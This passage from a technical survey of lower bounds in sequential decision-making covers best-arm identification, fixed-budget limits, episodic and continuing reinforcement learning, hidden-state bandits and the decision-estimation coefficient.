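A learner who does not know how small the gaps are also needs more samples. Farrell showed that this adds a factor of log log(1/Δ) for tests of power one, and the same factor appears when a learner compares two arms. No argument that starts from one fixed instance can produce this factor, because for any particular gap Δ, some algorithm with error probability at most δ on every instance needs only order log(1/δ)/Δ² samples at that gap.

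Chen and Li (2015), in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity for Best Arm Identification*, found the corresponding cost for many arms. The best algorithms at the time needed order

Σ_a ( log(1/δ) + log log(1/Δ_a) )/Δ_a²

pulls, with the sum over the suboptimal arms, and other researchers had described this as optimal. Chen and Li improved it by replacing log log(1/Δ_a) with log log min(K, 1/Δ_a) for every arm except the runner-up. They also proved that a log log K term is sometimes necessary. For δ < 0.005 and any large enough K, every algorithm needs at least order log log K · Σ_a 1/Δ_a² pulls on some instance with K arms.

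The hard instances spread the difficulty evenly over many scales. For each i from 0 to m, where m is of order log K, there are 4^{m−i} arms with gap 2^{−i}, so each scale contributes 4^m to the sum of 1/Δ_a². The remaining arms are far below the best.

The proof turns a fast best-arm algorithm into a fast test. The tester has one arm with an unknown mean and must decide whether it lies above or below a known value ξ. It places this arm in a hard instance whose best arm has mean ξ, and runs the best-arm algorithm. If the unknown mean is ξ − 2^{−i}, the unknown arm is one more bad arm at scale i, so the algorithm should use few pulls on it. A second copy, with the unknown arm's rewards reflected around ξ, covers means above ξ. The tester stops when either copy finishes. A best-arm algorithm that was fast on all the hard instances would make this test fast at a large share of the scales. But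 Chen and Li show that for at least 90% of the gaps 2^{−i}, a test with a small error probability needs at least order 4^i · log m samples. Since m is of order log K, the log m factor gives the log log K in the lower bound.

The term is small in practice. For a million arms, log log K is 2.6, compared with log(1/δ) = 5.3 at δ = 0.005.

Not all instances have this extra cost. Chen, Li and Qiao (2016), in *Towards Instance Optimal Bounds for Best Arm Identification*, study a conjectured formula for each instance. Group the suboptimal arms by gap, with boundaries at powers of ½, and let p_i be the share of H = Σ_a 1/Δ_a² that comes from group i. The gap entropy is

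Ent = Σ_i p_i log(1/p_i),

and the conjecture is that the best possible number of pulls is of order H · (log(1/δ) + Ent). A single algorithm should attain this on every instance, apart from an additional Farrell term for the best two arms. If all gaps are equal, Ent is zero. With 64 arms at gap 1, 16 at ½, 4 at ¼ and 1 at ⅛, each group contributes 64 to H, and Ent is log 4 ≈ 1.39.

Chen, Li and Qiao proved most of this. Their algorithm attains the main term, but its additional term is too large by a factor polynomial in log K and log(1/δ). Their lower bound covers instances whose gaps are powers of ½, for algorithms that never need more samples when a suboptimal arm is removed. They note that all earlier algorithms had guarantees of this kind.

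### Pull counts under the wrong instance

With a fixed budget of T pulls, let p_T(ν) be the error probability on ν, and let ν′ be an alternative with a different best arm. To bound p_T(ν) from below, we have to apply the transportation lemma with the two instances exchanged. The event is that the algorithm names the best arm of ν′, which has probability close to 1 under ν′ and at most p_T(ν) under ν. To leading order, the result is

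log(1/p_T(ν)) ≤ Σ_a E_ν′[N_a(T)] · KL(ν′_a, ν_a).

The inequality bounds the error under ν using average pull counts under ν′. In the fixed-confidence setting, the counts under ν appear in the inequality for every alternative, so a single set of pull proportions has to work against all of them, which leads to the characteristic time. Here the counts depend on ν′, and an algorithm may split its pulls differently on each alternative.

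With two arms, this problem can be avoided because the two counts sum to T. The right-hand side is therefore at most T times the larger of the two divergences, however the samples are split. Kaufmann and colleagues choose the ν′ that minimizes this larger divergence. In the fixed-confidence setting, choosing ν′ the same way gives a bound with KL(ν_a, ν′_a) in place of KL(ν′_a, ν_a). For normal arms with known variances, swapping the arguments does not change the divergence, which is why the two settings are equally hard.

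For Bernoulli arms it does matter. The table gives the factors that multiply log(1/δ), where δ is the error probability to be reached.

| Means of the two arms | Fixed budget, best split | Fixed budget, equal split | Fixed confidence, lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and 0.1 | 98.8 | 99.0 | 100.1 |
| 0.1 and 0.01 | 39.1 | 40.4 | 43.5 |

Kaufmann and colleagues prove that, for two Bernoulli arms, the fixed-budget factor is always smaller than the fixed-confidence factor. This reverses the result for Wald's test, where stopping early saved up to three quarters of the samples. The difference is small in these examples, and splitting the pulls equally between the arms loses little. The best split depends on the unknown means. For means of 0.1 and 0.01, it gives 59% of the pulls to the better arm. Kaufmann and colleagues did not know whether a single algorithm could attain the best factor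 for every pair of means.

### The price of an unknown difficulty

With more than two arms, a natural guess was that the error falls like exp(−cT/H) for some constant c, where H is again roughly the sum of 1/Δ_a². Algorithms existed with guarantees of this form, but they needed to know H. Carpentier and Locatelli (2016), in *Tight (Lower) Bounds for the Fixed Budget Best Arm Identification Bandit Problem*, proved that a learner who does not know H must do worse. For large T, every algorithm has an error probability of at least about

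exp( −cT/(H log K) )

on at least one problem. An older algorithm called Successive Rejects, which drops the worst-looking arm at the end of each phase, attains this rate up to the constant. With fixed confidence there is no such penalty, because a learner can keep sampling for longer when the problem turns out to be hard.

According to *On Best-Arm Identification with a Fixed Budget in Non-Parametric Multi-Armed Bandits* (2022), the proof uses only K Bernoulli problems, and each alternative changes a base problem. A simple version shows where the logarithm comes from. In the base problem, arm 1 has mean ½ and each other arm a has mean ½ − d_a. Alternative a raises the mean of arm a to ½ + d_a, and the divergence between the two versions of that arm is about 8d_a² per pull. If the algorithm pulls arm a n_a times on average in the base problem, its error probability on alternative a is at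 least about exp(−8 d_a² n_a).

Let H_a be the value of H in alternative a. To keep the error probability in every alternative a below exp(−cT/H_a), the algorithm needs n_a ≥ cT/(8 d_a² H_a) for every a. These counts cannot sum to more than T. If d_a grows in proportion to a, then the number of arms with means close to that of arm a in its alternative is about a, so d_a² H_a is of order a. The sum of 1/a over the arms is about log K, so c can be at most of order 1/log K.

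This is a minimax result, so it gives no separate bound for each problem.

### No single complexity

In the fixed-confidence setting, Track-and-Stop attains the characteristic time on every instance. *On the Existence of a Complexity in Fixed Budget Bandit Identification* (Degenne, 2023) asks whether the fixed-budget setting has a similar quantity, called a complexity. The error exponent is the limit of log(1/p_T(ν))/T. A complexity would be a formula for an exponent that no algorithm exceeds on any instance and that a single algorithm attains on all of them.

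Degenne proves that if a complexity exists, it is the exponent of the best static strategy, which pulls each arm a fixed share of the time, with the best shares for the given ν. This strategy may do badly on other instances, but it is still a valid algorithm, so any upper bound on the exponent at ν must be at least as large as what it achieves there. For two Bernoulli arms, no single algorithm attains this exponent on every instance, which answers the question that Kaufmann and colleagues had left open.

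Degenne also proved that no complexity exists for normal arms with variance 1, but only when K is at least e^{80/3}, or about 380 billion. Goldberger (2026), in *Fundamental Limitations of Fixed-Budget Best-Arm Identification*, settled the remaining cases. For any K ≥ 3 and any one-parameter natural exponential family, such as Bernoulli, Poisson or normal with known variance, every algorithm has an instance on which the best static exponent is larger than its own by a factor of at least

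1 + Σ_{j=3}^K 1/(1 + √(j−1))².

To reach the same small error on such an instance, the algorithm needs 1.17 times as many samples with 3 arms, 1.8 times as many with 10 and 5.5 times as many with 1,000.

The proof avoids the problem of the wrong instance by fixing a base instance x and bounding the errors on several alternatives to x. All these bounds contain the same w_a, the share of pulls that the algorithm gives arm a on x. Let x have three normal arms with variance 1 and means 0, −1 and −L³, where L is very large. To leading order, the two alternatives compare as follows.

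| Means in the alternative | Best static exponent | Largest exponent the algorithm can reach |
|---|---|---|
| −√L, √L − 1, −L³ | L/2 | (w₁ + w₂) · L/2 |
| 0, −1, L³√L | L⁷/11.7 | w₃ · L⁷/2 |

The algorithm's exponents are at most w₁ + w₂ and 5.83 w₃ times the respective best static exponents. The shares w₁, w₂ and w₃ sum to 1, so the smaller of these factors is at most 0.854, or 1/1.17.

The algorithm's behaviour on x matters here even though a single pull of arm 3 tells x apart from the second alternative almost perfectly. The exponent describes extremely rare runs, and the bound comes from those in which data from the alternative happen to look like data from x. In those runs, the algorithm divides its pulls as it would on x.

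For other exponential families, Goldberger shrinks all the means towards one value, where KL divergence is nearly proportional to the squared difference between the means. The result also matters in simulation studies, where many adaptive algorithms aim to make their sampling shares converge to the best static ones. Even if the shares converge, the error may not fall at the static rate, and by Goldberger's theorem, no adaptive algorithm can guarantee that rate on every instance.

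*Fixed Budget is No Harder Than Fixed Confidence in Best-Arm Identification* (2026) uses a reduction at finite sample sizes to show that the fixed-budget problem needs more samples than the fixed-confidence one by at most logarithmic factors. Both the log K penalty and Goldberger's factor are consistent with this bound.

### Where the inequalities lose

Even when comparing two instances gives a bound of the right order, its numerical value can be far from what an algorithm needs. Balsubramani separates the standard proof into steps and works out how much each step weakens the bound.

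| Step | What the step loses |
|---|---|
| Write the divergence as a sum over expected pulls | Nothing |
| Summarise the history by an event or by a fraction of pulls | The evidence that remains in the history once the summary is known |
| Replace behaviour on the alternative by the algorithm's guarantee | The difference between, for example, the permitted and the real error probability |
| Optimise over alternatives and shares of pulls | The difference between the algorithm's own shares and the best ones |
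| Let T grow or δ shrink | The difference between the limit and a finite problem |

By the chain rule, the loss in the second step is exactly the KL divergence between the two histories given the summary, averaged under ν. If the arms come from a one-parameter exponential family whose natural statistic is the reward, this loss is zero when the summary lists each arm's number of pulls and total reward. Proofs use coarser summaries because the algorithm's guarantee concerns only its final answer or its regret.

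The third step can weaken the bound a lot. Suppose the permitted error is 5%, but the algorithm's actual error is 1% on both instances. The lower bound uses a divergence of 2.65, although an algorithm with 1% error must collect at least 4.50.

All the losses except the last can be computed from an algorithm's own runs, although the third also requires a numerical guarantee such as δ. Balsubramani computed them for seven published sources, including movie ratings, the accuracies of trained models, an oat trial and an engine-replacement problem. When the task was to identify the best of several trained models, the third step usually had the largest loss, as it did for Wald's test. This finding is less secure for the trained models because it relies on an estimate of the error probability on the most confusing alternative. In a control with a known answer, the estimate was too low, which exaggerates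 the loss.

For regret, the last step matters most. The regret of algorithms that attain the Lai–Robbins constant stayed below the asymptotic formula at every horizon Balsubramani tried. Using the algorithms' actual regrets instead of the asymptotic guarantee gives a valid bound at finite T, but on problems with one unknown arm, that bound required far fewer pulls than the algorithms made.

Balsubramani also examines a sharper form of the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality. Let D = KL(P, P′) and let ρ = ∫√(p p′) be the Hellinger integral, the midpoint between the two distributions on a logarithmic scale. For every event A,

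P(A) + P′(Aᶜ) ≥ 1 − √(1 − ρ²).

The inequality goes back to Le Cam. Bretagnolle–Huber has ½exp(−D) on its right-hand side, and ρ² is never smaller than exp(−D), so the midpoint form is always at least as strong. For the coins with biases 0.5 and 0.6, it gives a lower bound of 164 tosses to bring both errors down to 5%, compared with 79 from Bretagnolle–Huber.

The gain in the exponent is the ratio of D to log(1/ρ²). It is exactly 2 for a fixed number of pulls of a normal arm and 2.01 for these coins, but it can be much smaller for adaptive algorithms. The difference between D and log(1/ρ²) comes from Jensen's inequality and is zero if the log-likelihood ratio takes the same value on every run. A good regret algorithm nearly meets this condition, because it stops pulling an arm once the evidence against it reaches about log T.

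Balsubramani ran KL-UCB on the movie ratings and raised the mean of the arm closest to the best. The gain was 2.02 after 25 rounds and 1.09 after 3,000. Across the standard algorithms, the gain ranged from 1.03 to 1.40 after 3,000 rounds.

Even a large gain in the exponent does not directly raise the number of pulls required, because the expected pulls under ν determine D but not ρ. If the two error probabilities sum to at most 0.1, the midpoint form raises the required D only from 1.61 to 1.66, still well below the 2.30 that data processing gives. The midpoint exponent can also be bounded using pull counts, but these are counts on a third instance, whose arms lie between those of ν and ν′. On the movie ratings, the algorithms pulled the altered arm several times as often on that instance as on ν.

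## Reinforcement learning, 2010 to 2021

A bandit learner can pull any arm in any round, whereas a learner in a Markov decision process must reach a state before it can try an action there. The change of measure still works, with visits to state–action pairs in place of pulls, but a hard instance must also account for how long it takes to reach a state and how long a good decision continues to yield reward.

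Most of the theory concerns episodic problems, in which the learner plays T episodes of H steps, called stages, in a process with S states and A actions. T now counts episodes, so the learner takes HT steps in all. Taking action a in state s at stage h gives a reward between 0 and 1 and moves the learner to a next state drawn from a distribution p_h(·|s, a). The transitions p_h may be the same at every stage or vary with h. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the regret is the best policy's expected total reward over T episodes minus the learner's.

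### The divergence between two trajectories

Suppose ν and ν′ have the same rewards but different transitions, p_h and p′_h. Write μ for the distribution of the first state and π for the algorithm's rule, which may use everything it has seen. Under ν, the probability of one episode given the past is

μ(s₁) · Π_{h<H} π(a_h | past) · p_h(s_{h+1} | s_h, a_h).

Under ν′ only the last factor changes, so μ cancels in the ratio, and so does π, as in the bandit proofs. The log-likelihood ratio is therefore a sum over steps of log(p_h/p′_h). When the learner takes action a in state s at stage h, this term has mean KL(p_h(·|s,a), p′_h(·|s,a)) under ν. Grouping the steps by stage, state and action gives

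KL(P, P′) = Σ_{h,s,a} E_ν[N_{h,s,a}] · KL( p_h(·|s,a), p′_h(·|s,a) ),

where N_{h,s,a} is the number of episodes in which the learner takes action a in state s at stage h. If the reward distributions differ too, and each reward is independent of the next state, every visit also adds the divergence between the two reward distributions. If the transitions do not depend on the stage, visits at all stages combine into one count per state–action pair. As in Wald's identity, the formula still holds if the algorithm decides after each episode whether to stop.

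For example, suppose two instances differ only in one action in one state. That action leads to a good outcome with probability 0.5 under ν and 0.6 under ν′. A learner reaches the state 200 times in 1,000 episodes and takes the action on 50 of those visits. The divergence is 50 × 0.0204 ≈ 1.02, and the other 150 visits add nothing.

### A tree with one good leaf

*Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs* (Darwiche Domingues, Ménard and colleagues, 2020) used this identity to prove lower bounds on regret and sample complexity from a single family of instances. Each instance has a waiting state, a tree of states, a good state and a bad state.

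Every episode starts in the waiting state, which the learner can leave at any of the first W stages. It then enters the root of the tree, where each action leads deterministically to a different branch. It reaches one of L leaves d stages after it leaves the waiting state. From a leaf, every action leads to the good state or the bad state with probability ½ each, and the learner stays there until the episode ends. The good state gives a reward of 1 per stage from stage W + d + 1 onwards, and all other rewards are zero. Because rewards start so late, the learner loses none by waiting.

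This is the reference instance ν, in which all policies are equally good. Each alternative raises the probability of reaching the good state to ½ + ε for exactly one combination of leaf, action and stage.

The tree is needed because A actions can lead from one state to at most A different states. It has at least S/4 leaves, and the learner can reach any of them in a number of stages that grows like log S. The moves inside the tree are the same in every instance, so they add nothing to the divergence.

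With two actions and four levels, the tree has 15 states, of which 8 are leaves, and S is 18. Let H = 30 and W = 10. The learner has 10 × 8 × 2 = 160 combinations to choose from, and the good state gives reward during the last 16 stages. If ε is 0.05, the average reward per episode is 16 × 0.55 = 8.8 for the right combination and 8 for any other.

The learner tries exactly one combination in each episode, so the problem is a bandit with K = W·L·A arms, each of which gives a reward of either 0 or m = H − W − d.

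### The regret bound

The bandit argument of Garivier and colleagues now applies, with visits to combinations in place of pulls. Some combination i has at most T/K visits on average under the reference. In the alternative ν′ where i is the good one, every episode that misses i adds mε to the regret. One visit to i has divergence at most 4ε² for ε up to ¼, so Pinsker's inequality gives

E_ν′[N_i]/T ≤ 1/K + ε√(2T/K).

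The regret there is therefore at least

mεT · ( 1 − 1/K − ε√(2T/K) ).

Choosing ε = (1 − 1/K) · √(K/(8T)) makes this as large as possible and gives

(1 − 1/K)² · m√(KT)/(4√2).

In the example with 160 combinations and 10,000 episodes, ε is 0.044 and the regret is at least about 3,500, or 0.35 per episode.

It remains to choose W. A longer wait gives more combinations but leaves fewer stages that pay. The product m√W is largest when W is a third of H − d, so taking W = H/3 is close to the best choice. If the tree is shallow enough that d is at most H/3, then m is at least H/3 and K is at least HSA/12. The bound is then of order

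H · √(HSAT) = √(H³SAT).

The lower bound depends on the number of states and the number of actions because the learner has to test each leaf–action pair separately. It depends on the horizon H in two ways. One good decision affects the reward of about H stages, which puts a factor of H outside the square root. The learner also has to find the right stage among about H, which puts another factor of H inside the square root.

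For T ≥ HSA, Darwiche Domingues and colleagues give the constant 1/(48√6). It yields only about 840 in the example because it must hold for every permitted tree. Chi Jin and co-authors had stated the same rate in 2018, with a proof sketch that adapted earlier instances.

### Why the horizon's exponent changes

Now suppose the transitions must be the same at every stage. An action that is good at stage 12 is then good at stage 5 too, and a visit at either stage gives information about the same unknown probability. Waiting no longer creates new combinations. Darwiche Domingues and colleagues therefore remove the waiting state and start each episode at the root, which leaves K = L·A combinations. The good state can pay as soon as the learner reaches it, so m is close to H. The bound becomes of order

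H · √(SAT) = √(H²SAT).

In the example, the number of combinations falls from 160 to 16, while the number of stages that give reward rises from 16 to 26. The lower bound on regret after 10,000 episodes falls from about 3,500 to about 1,600.

Both rates require episodes long enough for the learner to cross the tree. If H is small compared with log S, the learner cannot reach most of the states. The bounds then hold with S replaced by a number of order A^{H/3}, the size of a tree that fits into a third of an episode.

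### Finding a good policy

The same family limits how quickly a learner can find a policy whose expected reward per episode is within ε of the best, with error probability at most δ. The advantage of the good combination is now 2ε/m, so the best policy earns 2ε more per episode than a policy that always misses it. A policy that chooses the good combination with probability x falls short of the best by 2ε(1 − x), so it is within ε only if x exceeds ½.

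Let E_i be the event that the returned policy chooses combination i with probability above ½. In the alternative where i is good, E_i has probability at least 1 − δ. Under the reference, at most one of the K events can occur at a time, so their probabilities sum to at most 1. For each i, the decomposition and data processing give

E_ν[N_i] · kl(½, ½ + 2ε/m) ≥ (1 − P(E_i)) · log(1/δ) − log 2.

The visits to all combinations sum to the number of episodes τ, so adding these inequalities gives

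E_ν[τ] ≥ [ (K − 1) log(1/δ) − K log 2 ] / kl(½, ½ + 2ε/m).

The divergence is of order ε²/m², so the bound is of order K·m²·log(1/δ)/ε². With transitions that change by stage, this is

(H³SA/ε²) · log(1/δ),

and with fixed transitions it is (H²SA/ε²) · log(1/δ). For ε = 1 and δ = 0.05, the example needs at least about 11,300 episodes in the first case and 2,800 in the second.

Christoph Dann and Emma Brunskill proved the H² rate in 2015, but only for algorithms that return a deterministic policy. The events E_i also cover randomized policies, because a policy can choose at most one combination with probability above ½.

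A similar lower bound applies to the number of bad episodes for a learner that never stops. An episode is bad if its policy's value is more than ε below the best. Suppose an algorithm plays a deterministic policy in each episode and has at most B bad episodes with probability at least 1 − δ. Running it for 2B + 1 episodes and returning the policy it played most often would then identify the good combination. So B must also be at least of order (H³SA/ε²) · log(1/δ) when transitions can change.

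### Continuing problems and free sampling

Many problems have no episodes. Thomas Jaksch, Ronald Ortner and Peter Auer studied a learner that acts in one continuous run of T steps with fixed transitions, and compared its reward with the best long-run average. Their 2010 lower bound on regret is of order

√(DSAT),

where the diameter D measures how hard it is to get around. For each pair of states, take the shortest average time in which any policy gets from the first to the second. D is the longest of these times. As Darwiche Domingues and colleagues describe them, the hard instances have bad states that pay 0 and good states that pay 1.

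The diameter D plays the same role as the horizon H in the episodic bound √(H²SAT), but it appears under the root as D rather than D² because T now counts steps instead of episodes. A run of T steps contains about T/D stretches of length D, and substituting D for H and T/D for the number of episodes in the episodic bound gives √(DSAT).

The same expression can therefore mean different bounds, depending on whether T counts steps or episodes. For T episodes of H steps each, or n = HT steps in total, the lower bounds are √(HSAn) for fixed transitions and √(H²SAn) for changing ones. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) gives the episodic lower bound as √(H²SAT) with T counting steps, which is the bound for changing transitions. If T counted episodes, the same formula would be the weaker bound for fixed transitions.

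Mohammad Gheshlaghi Azar, Rémi Munos and Bert Kappen considered a learner that need not travel at all. It can ask for a sample of the next state from any state–action pair, as with a simulator. Rewards are discounted, so that a reward k steps ahead counts γ^k times as much as one now, and 1/(1−γ) acts as the horizon. Their lower bound, which appeared in a journal in 2013, is of order

SA/((1−γ)³ε²) · log(1/δ)

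samples.

The cubic dependence on the horizon appears when one action decides how long a stream of rewards lasts. The tree would not produce it, because a learner that could sample the leaves directly would need only order H²/ε² samples of each state-action pair when transitions are fixed. Suppose a state gives a reward of 1 per step, and an action keeps the learner there with probability p and otherwise ends the rewards for good. The value of the state is then 1/(1−γp). For γ = 0.99, it is 50.3 at p = 0.99 and 52.9 at p = 0.991. The divergence between these two probabilities is only 0.000054, so by Wald's bound a test with 5% error needs about 49,000 samples to distinguish them. Raising γ and the first p to 0.999 makes the horizon ten times as long. The same difference in value then comes from a change in p about 100 times smaller, and detecting it takes about 1,000 times as many samples.

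The table collects the rates without constants. Both S and A are finite, and all the lower bounds are minimax.

| Problem | Quantity bounded | Lower bound | Matching algorithm, up to logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes, fixed transitions | Regret over T episodes | √(H²SAT) | Yes, for large T |
| Episodes, transitions that change by stage | Regret over T episodes | √(H³SAT) | Yes, for large T |
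| Episodes, fixed transitions | Episodes to find a policy within ε of the best | (H²SA/ε²) log(1/δ) | Yes, for small ε |
| Episodes, transitions that change by stage | Episodes to find a policy within ε of the best | (H³SA/ε²) log(1/δ) | Yes, for small ε |
| One continuing run with diameter D | Regret over T steps | √(DSAT) | Yes |
| Discounted rewards, any pair sampled on request | Samples to find a policy within ε of the best | SA/((1−γ)³ε²) · log(1/δ) | Yes, for small ε |

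For fixed transitions, an optimistic algorithm that Azar, Ian Osband and Munos published in 2017 matches the lower bound on regret. To find a good policy at the rate in the third row, the learner can run an algorithm of this kind several times, take the policy from a random episode of each run, and test these candidates against one another. For changing transitions, *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* reports that several recent algorithms attain the regret bound. Darwiche Domingues and colleagues name BPI-UCBVI, by Ménard and co-authors, as matching the bound for finding a good policy. Darwiche Domingues and colleagues also list Jin's Q-learning algorithm as matching the regret bound, but its guarantee of √(H³SAT) counts T in steps, so it exceeds the lower bound by a factor of √H.

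The lower bound for the continuing problem took longer to match. The algorithm in the 2010 paper has regret of order DS√(AT), which exceeds the bound by a factor of √(DS). Zihan Zhang and Xiangyang Ji matched the bound up to logarithms in 2019. Azar, Munos and Kappen matched their own lower bound for sampling on request by estimating the transitions and then computing the best policy for the estimates.

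### Bandits with hidden states

All these bounds assume that the learner sees the state. *Learning in Markovian bandits with non-observable states and constrained decision epochs* (Hira, Boone and colleagues, 2026) proves lower bounds for a problem in which the learner sees only rewards. In a Markovian bandit, each arm has its own state. Playing an arm gives a reward between 0 and 1 that depends on the arm's state, and the state then changes at random. The states of the other arms may stay the same or change too. One example is a sender that chooses among radio channels without seeing which are clear, and that can switch only after a successful transmission.

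Hira and colleagues measure regret against the best single arm, played from start to finish. This standard is demanding only if switching between arms does not help. They prove that, up to a constant, switching does not help in "self-degrading" problems, where an idle arm's state does not improve on average, given what the learner has seen.

Their first lower bound applies to consistent algorithms that switch rarely, meaning the number of times the algorithm switches away from an arm grows more slowly than the number of times it plays that arm. If the best arm is unique and its long-run average reward is below 1, the regret of such an algorithm grows faster than any constant times log T.

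The alternative changes one suboptimal arm a. Each time the learner plays this arm, it now jumps with a small probability q to a new state, where it gives reward 1 forever, and otherwise behaves as before. Arm a is therefore the best arm in the long run, but its rewards look the same as before until the jump happens. Each play adds at most log(1/(1−q)), or about q, to the divergence. This bound holds even if the learner sees the hidden moves, so by data processing it also holds for the rewards alone.

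To finish the proof, Hira and colleagues use an inequality from a 2025 paper by Boone and Odalric-Ambrym Maillard. For any positive quantity X that the history determines,

KL(P, P′) ≥ E_P[log X] − log E_P′[X].

It follows from Jensen's inequality, because E_P[log X − L] is at most log E_P[X · exp(−L)], and the change of measure makes this at most log E_P′[X]. Let X be the number of rounds in which the algorithm plays arms other than a. On the original instance X is nearly T, so the first term is about log T. On the alternative the average of X grows more slowly than every power of T, so the second term is negligible beside log T. Therefore

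E_ν[N_a(T)] ≥ (1 − o(1)) · log T / log(1/(1−q)).

For q = 0.01 this is about 100 log T plays, and for q = 0.001 about 1,000 log T. Since q can be as small as we like, no constant multiple of log T is enough for every q. The same happens in an ordinary bandit when rewards have no known upper limit. Here every reward is at most 1, but a hidden state can give a reward of 1 in every remaining round.

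The condition on switching is used to convert plays of bad arms into regret. An algorithm that switches often might collect good rewards from a bad arm's early states, so its regret could be lower than would be expected from the number of plays. Hira and colleagues conjecture that the condition is unnecessary for self-degrading problems.

Their worst-case bound needs neither consistency nor rare switching. For every T and every algorithm, some instance has regret of at least 11T/4800. In the first instance, arm 1 gives an average reward of ½ and arm 2 always gives 0. In the alternative, each play of arm 2 has probability 6/T of moving it to a state that gives reward 1. With T = 10,000, this jump takes 1,667 plays on average, so a learner that always played arm 2 would collect about 8,300, compared with 5,000 from arm 1. To have a good chance of discovering this, the learner must play arm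 2 for a fixed fraction of the T rounds, even though it has given no reward so far. If arm 2 always gives 0, those plays add regret proportional to T. If the learner plays arm 2 less, then by the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality it will often miss the jump when there is one. The lower bound at T = 10,000 is only about 23, but it grows linearly in T, while the corresponding bound for an ordinary bandit grows like √T.

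Hira and colleagues' algorithm, UCB-NOM, comes close to the first lower bound. It plays the arm with the highest upper confidence bound until the number of plays of that arm has doubled. Its regret on each instance is of order f(T)² log T, where f is any function that grows without limit, however slowly. A slower-growing f gives a better rate but a longer initial period in which the confidence bounds may fail.

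Both difficulties disappear if the learner knows a limit on how much an arm's current state can affect its total future reward. In the alternatives, this effect is about 1/q because a learner must wait about that long for the jump, so a known limit excludes very small values of q. The limit must also cover the average wait until the learner may switch. If it is of order D, UCB-NOM has regret of order D² log T on each instance and at most of order D√(KT log T) in the worst case. These guarantees do not depend on the number of hidden states. Hira and colleagues leave open what happens when the learner knows the possible states but not this limit.

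## Hellinger distance and the decision-estimation coefficient, 2021 to 2026

Every lower bound so far needed its own hard instances, such as bandits with one raised arm, the corners of a cube or a tree with one good leaf. In *The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making*, Foster, Kakade and colleagues (2021) defined a single quantity, the decision-estimation coefficient (DEC), that bounds regret from below for any class of problems. The DEC measures information by squared Hellinger distance instead of KL divergence.

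In their framework, the learner makes a decision a in each round and then receives an observation, which includes a reward. The instance ν determines the observation's distribution, ν_a. In a bandit, a decision is an arm. In an episodic Markov decision process, a decision is a policy for a whole episode, the observation is everything that happens in that episode, and T counts episodes. The model class ℳ is the set of instances the learner considers possible, and it contains the true one.

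### Why KL divergence is too strict

Suppose one of 100 arms always gives a reward of 1 and the others always give 0. A learner that tries the arms in random order needs about 50 pulls on average to find the good one. A natural reference for a lower-bound proof is the average of the 100 instances, in which every pull of every arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.01.

One alternative to this reference is the instance in which arm 7 is the good one. A pull of arm 3 is then a coin toss that lands heads with probability 0.01 under the reference and 0 under the alternative. These coins have infinite KL divergence but a squared Hellinger distance of only about 0.01, so the divergence decomposition does not limit how much the learner can learn from one pull, even though the coins give the same result 99% of the time. A proof that used only alternatives with small KL divergence from the reference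 would therefore exclude instances that the learner cannot detect, and its lower bound would be too small.

The squared difference between mean rewards has the opposite defect, because it can miss information. Foster and colleagues give the example of a bandit with normal rewards in which the good arm's rewards encode that arm's number in binary digits far after the point. The means barely change, but one pull of the good arm identifies it. In a simpler example by Foster and Rakhlin, the good arm's rewards are always 0 or 1, while the other arms' rewards are normal. The squared Hellinger distance between these two reward distributions is 2, its largest possible value.

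Two long-known inequalities make Hellinger distance useful for both lower and upper bounds. The lower bounds use TV² ≤ H², which implies that no test can reliably separate two instances whose histories have distributions close in Hellinger distance. The upper bounds use H² ≤ KL, which lets a learner keep its estimation error in Hellinger distance small with standard likelihood-based methods.

### No exact chain rule

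Squared Hellinger distance lacks the exact chain rule that gives the divergence decomposition. Suppose a learner tosses a coin that lands heads with probability 0.01 under P and 0.04 under P′. If it lands heads, the learner runs an experiment that reveals the instance. The squared Hellinger distance between the toss's distributions under P and P′ is 0.0102. The experiment has squared distance 2, but the learner runs it with probability 0.01 under P, so it adds 0.02 on average. These two terms sum to 0.030, while the squared distance between the distributions of the complete history is 0.050.

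The sum is therefore too small here, but it is never too small by more than a constant factor. Foster and Rakhlin use the bound

H²(P, P′) ≤ 7 · E_P[ Σ_t H²_t ],

where H²_t is the squared Hellinger distance between the distributions of the t-th outcome given the past. The 2021 paper used a version with a factor of order log T in place of 7, except where no outcome is much more probable under one instance than under another.

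### Average profiles

Fix an algorithm and run it on an instance ν for T rounds. Its average profile is the list of shares

w_a = E_ν[N_a(T)] / T,

where N_a(T) counts how often it makes decision a. Equivalently, w is the distribution of the decision in a round picked at random. An algorithm that tosses three coins 700, 200 and 100 times on average in 1,000 rounds has the profile (0.7, 0.2, 0.1).

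For any profile w, write r_ν(w) for the regret per round on ν of a learner with that profile:

r_ν(w) = Σ_a w_a · ( μ*(ν) − μ_a(ν) ).

The algorithm's own regret on ν is then exactly T · r_ν(w). Its information also depends only on w. Define

H²_w(ν, ν′) = Σ_a w_a · H²(ν_a, ν′_a).

As in the divergence decomposition, the algorithm's own choices add nothing, so the bound with the factor 7 gives

H²(P, P′) ≤ 7T · H²_w(ν, ν′).

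Suppose the three coins are all fair under ν and have biases 0.5, 0.6 and 0.55 under ν′. For the profile above, H²_w is about 0.0023, and r_ν′(w) is 0.075. The algorithm's profile on ν′ may differ from w, but not by much if the two histories are hard to tell apart.

Two algorithms with the same profile on ν thus have the same regret there and the same bound on their information. Every profile w is also possible, since a learner can draw each decision at random from w. A lower-bound proof can therefore cover all profiles instead of all algorithms.

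### The constrained DEC

The hand-made √(KT) proof first runs the algorithm on a reference instance and then raises an arm that it rarely pulls. In terms of profiles, the proof looks for an alternative ν′ on which w has high regret but which is hard to distinguish from ν under w. The best any algorithm can do is to choose the profile that makes the worst such alternative as harmless as possible. This gives the constrained DEC at the reference ν:

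decᶜ(ε; ν) = min over w of max { r_ν′(w) : ν′ in ℳ with H²_w(ν, ν′) ≤ ε² }.

The value is zero if, for some w, no ν′ satisfies the constraint. The suitable radius ε is a small multiple of 1/√T, because the distance between the two histories is then at most a small constant. *Tight Guarantees for Interactive Decision Making with the Decision-Estimation Coefficient* (Foster, Golowich and Han, 2023) introduced this form. The coefficient of the whole class, decᶜ(ε), is the largest value over all references that are members of ℳ or mixtures of its members, where each reference is added to the class when its value is computed.

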